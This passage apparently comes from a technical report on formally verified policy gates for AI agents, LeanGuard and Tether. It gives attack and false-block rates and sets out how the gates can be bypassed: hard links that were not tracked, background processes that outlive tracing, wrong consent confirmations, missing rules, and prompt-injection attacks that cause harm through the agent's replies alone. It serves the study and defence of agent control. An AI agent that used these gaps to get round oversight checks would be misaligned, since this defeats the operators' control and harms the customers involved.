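In 1,390 runs without the gate, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with the gate they carried out none. Sankar and colleagues point out that this result is guaranteed, because the same rules determine which calls go ahead and which count as violations. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate only refused calls, and to 70.9 per cent when it also gave the reason, a drop small enough to be chance.

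On DTap, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But the agents had almost no permission to change anything, so their completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The telecom tasks are a better test because the harmless ones rarely require a change. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and agents completed as many harmless tasks as before.

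The researchers looked for gaps in the formal rules by having a language model check executed calls against the original written policy. With the gate on and giving reasons, the model flagged 97 calls in 88 runs, and the gate had allowed all 97.

| Reason for the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer had consented, where the formal policy requires consent | 38 |
| Facts that the gate had and the model did not | 22 |
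| Behaviour for which the formal policy has no rule | 34 |
| The call changed nothing | 3 |

Many of the objections were mistaken. For example, the model objected to roaming activations because it didn't know that the phone was abroad. But the review also found real omissions from the formal rules, such as a limit on the total amount of extra data a customer may buy. No proof about the gate could have revealed these, because such a proof takes the formal rules as given. A second reader with access to the original policy can find them, but with many false alarms.

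### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload". The command's changes take effect only if the policy allows every action. Tether also tracks which files contain sensitive data. If an agent copies a secret into a harmless report, Tether then treats the report as secret and blocks its upload.

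Besides proofs about the code that applies the rules, Sistla and colleagues prove seven statements about their 24-rule policy, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that secret data never reaches the agent's context if the agent starts without any. A language model writes each proof and Lean checks it. If a statement is false, the model looks for a sequence of allowed actions that violates it.

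Trying to prove a statement about what a check allows could find faults that testing one order at a time would miss, though someone still has to think of the statement. Suppose the purchasing company tries to prove that no sequence of allowed calls can commit more than 50,000 euros to one supplier in a day without approval. If its rule checks only single orders, the proof fails, and two orders of 31,000 euros to the same supplier on the same day are a counterexample.

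In tests on recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). In 17 of those 74 runs, Tether treated the agent as having read a secret file because a search command had opened it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6 per cent of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs.

These figures are favorable to Tether for two reasons. The researchers included only runs in which Tether could record and model every action, leaving out those with background processes or database queries. They also refined the policy by trying it on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether's error rates on new tasks may be higher.

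The proofs don't cover the translation from operating-system requests to actions, so Sistla and colleagues tested it separately. A program generated random chains of file operations with a known correct verdict, carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands, and compared Tether's verdict with the correct one. They also had a language model attack the system in ten tasks. They found, for example, that Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero.

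### What the proofs assume

The guarantees of both systems depend on conditions that the proofs don't establish. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, a proved gate could still fail.

| Assumption | Failure if it is false | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formal rules match the written policy | A rule is missing or wrong | LeanGuard had no rule for the total amount of extra data | Deliberate violations taken from the written policy |
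| The gate receives true facts | A correct rule gives the wrong verdict | Tether did not track hard links | Random tests with known answers |
| Every consequential action passes through the gate | An action goes unchecked | Tether's tracing stops when a command ends, but a background process may continue | Comparison with an independent record |
| The proved code is running, and other software obeys it | The verdict has no effect | One of eight servers has an old version | Live test orders and fingerprints |

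LeanGuard's consent check depends on the facts it is given. The gate proves that an unused confirmation exists for the exact call. In the experiments, a language model produced the confirmations from the conversation and sometimes got them wrong. The gate accepted one that left out a payment limit the customer had set, and the proof was still valid.

Both systems also leave out harm that consists only of words. In DTap, 289 attacks succeeded against LeanGuard when it gave reasons for its refusals, and the gate had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The damage was in the agent's replies, such as a false bill amount or a request for the customer's card details. Someone has to read those replies to find these failures.
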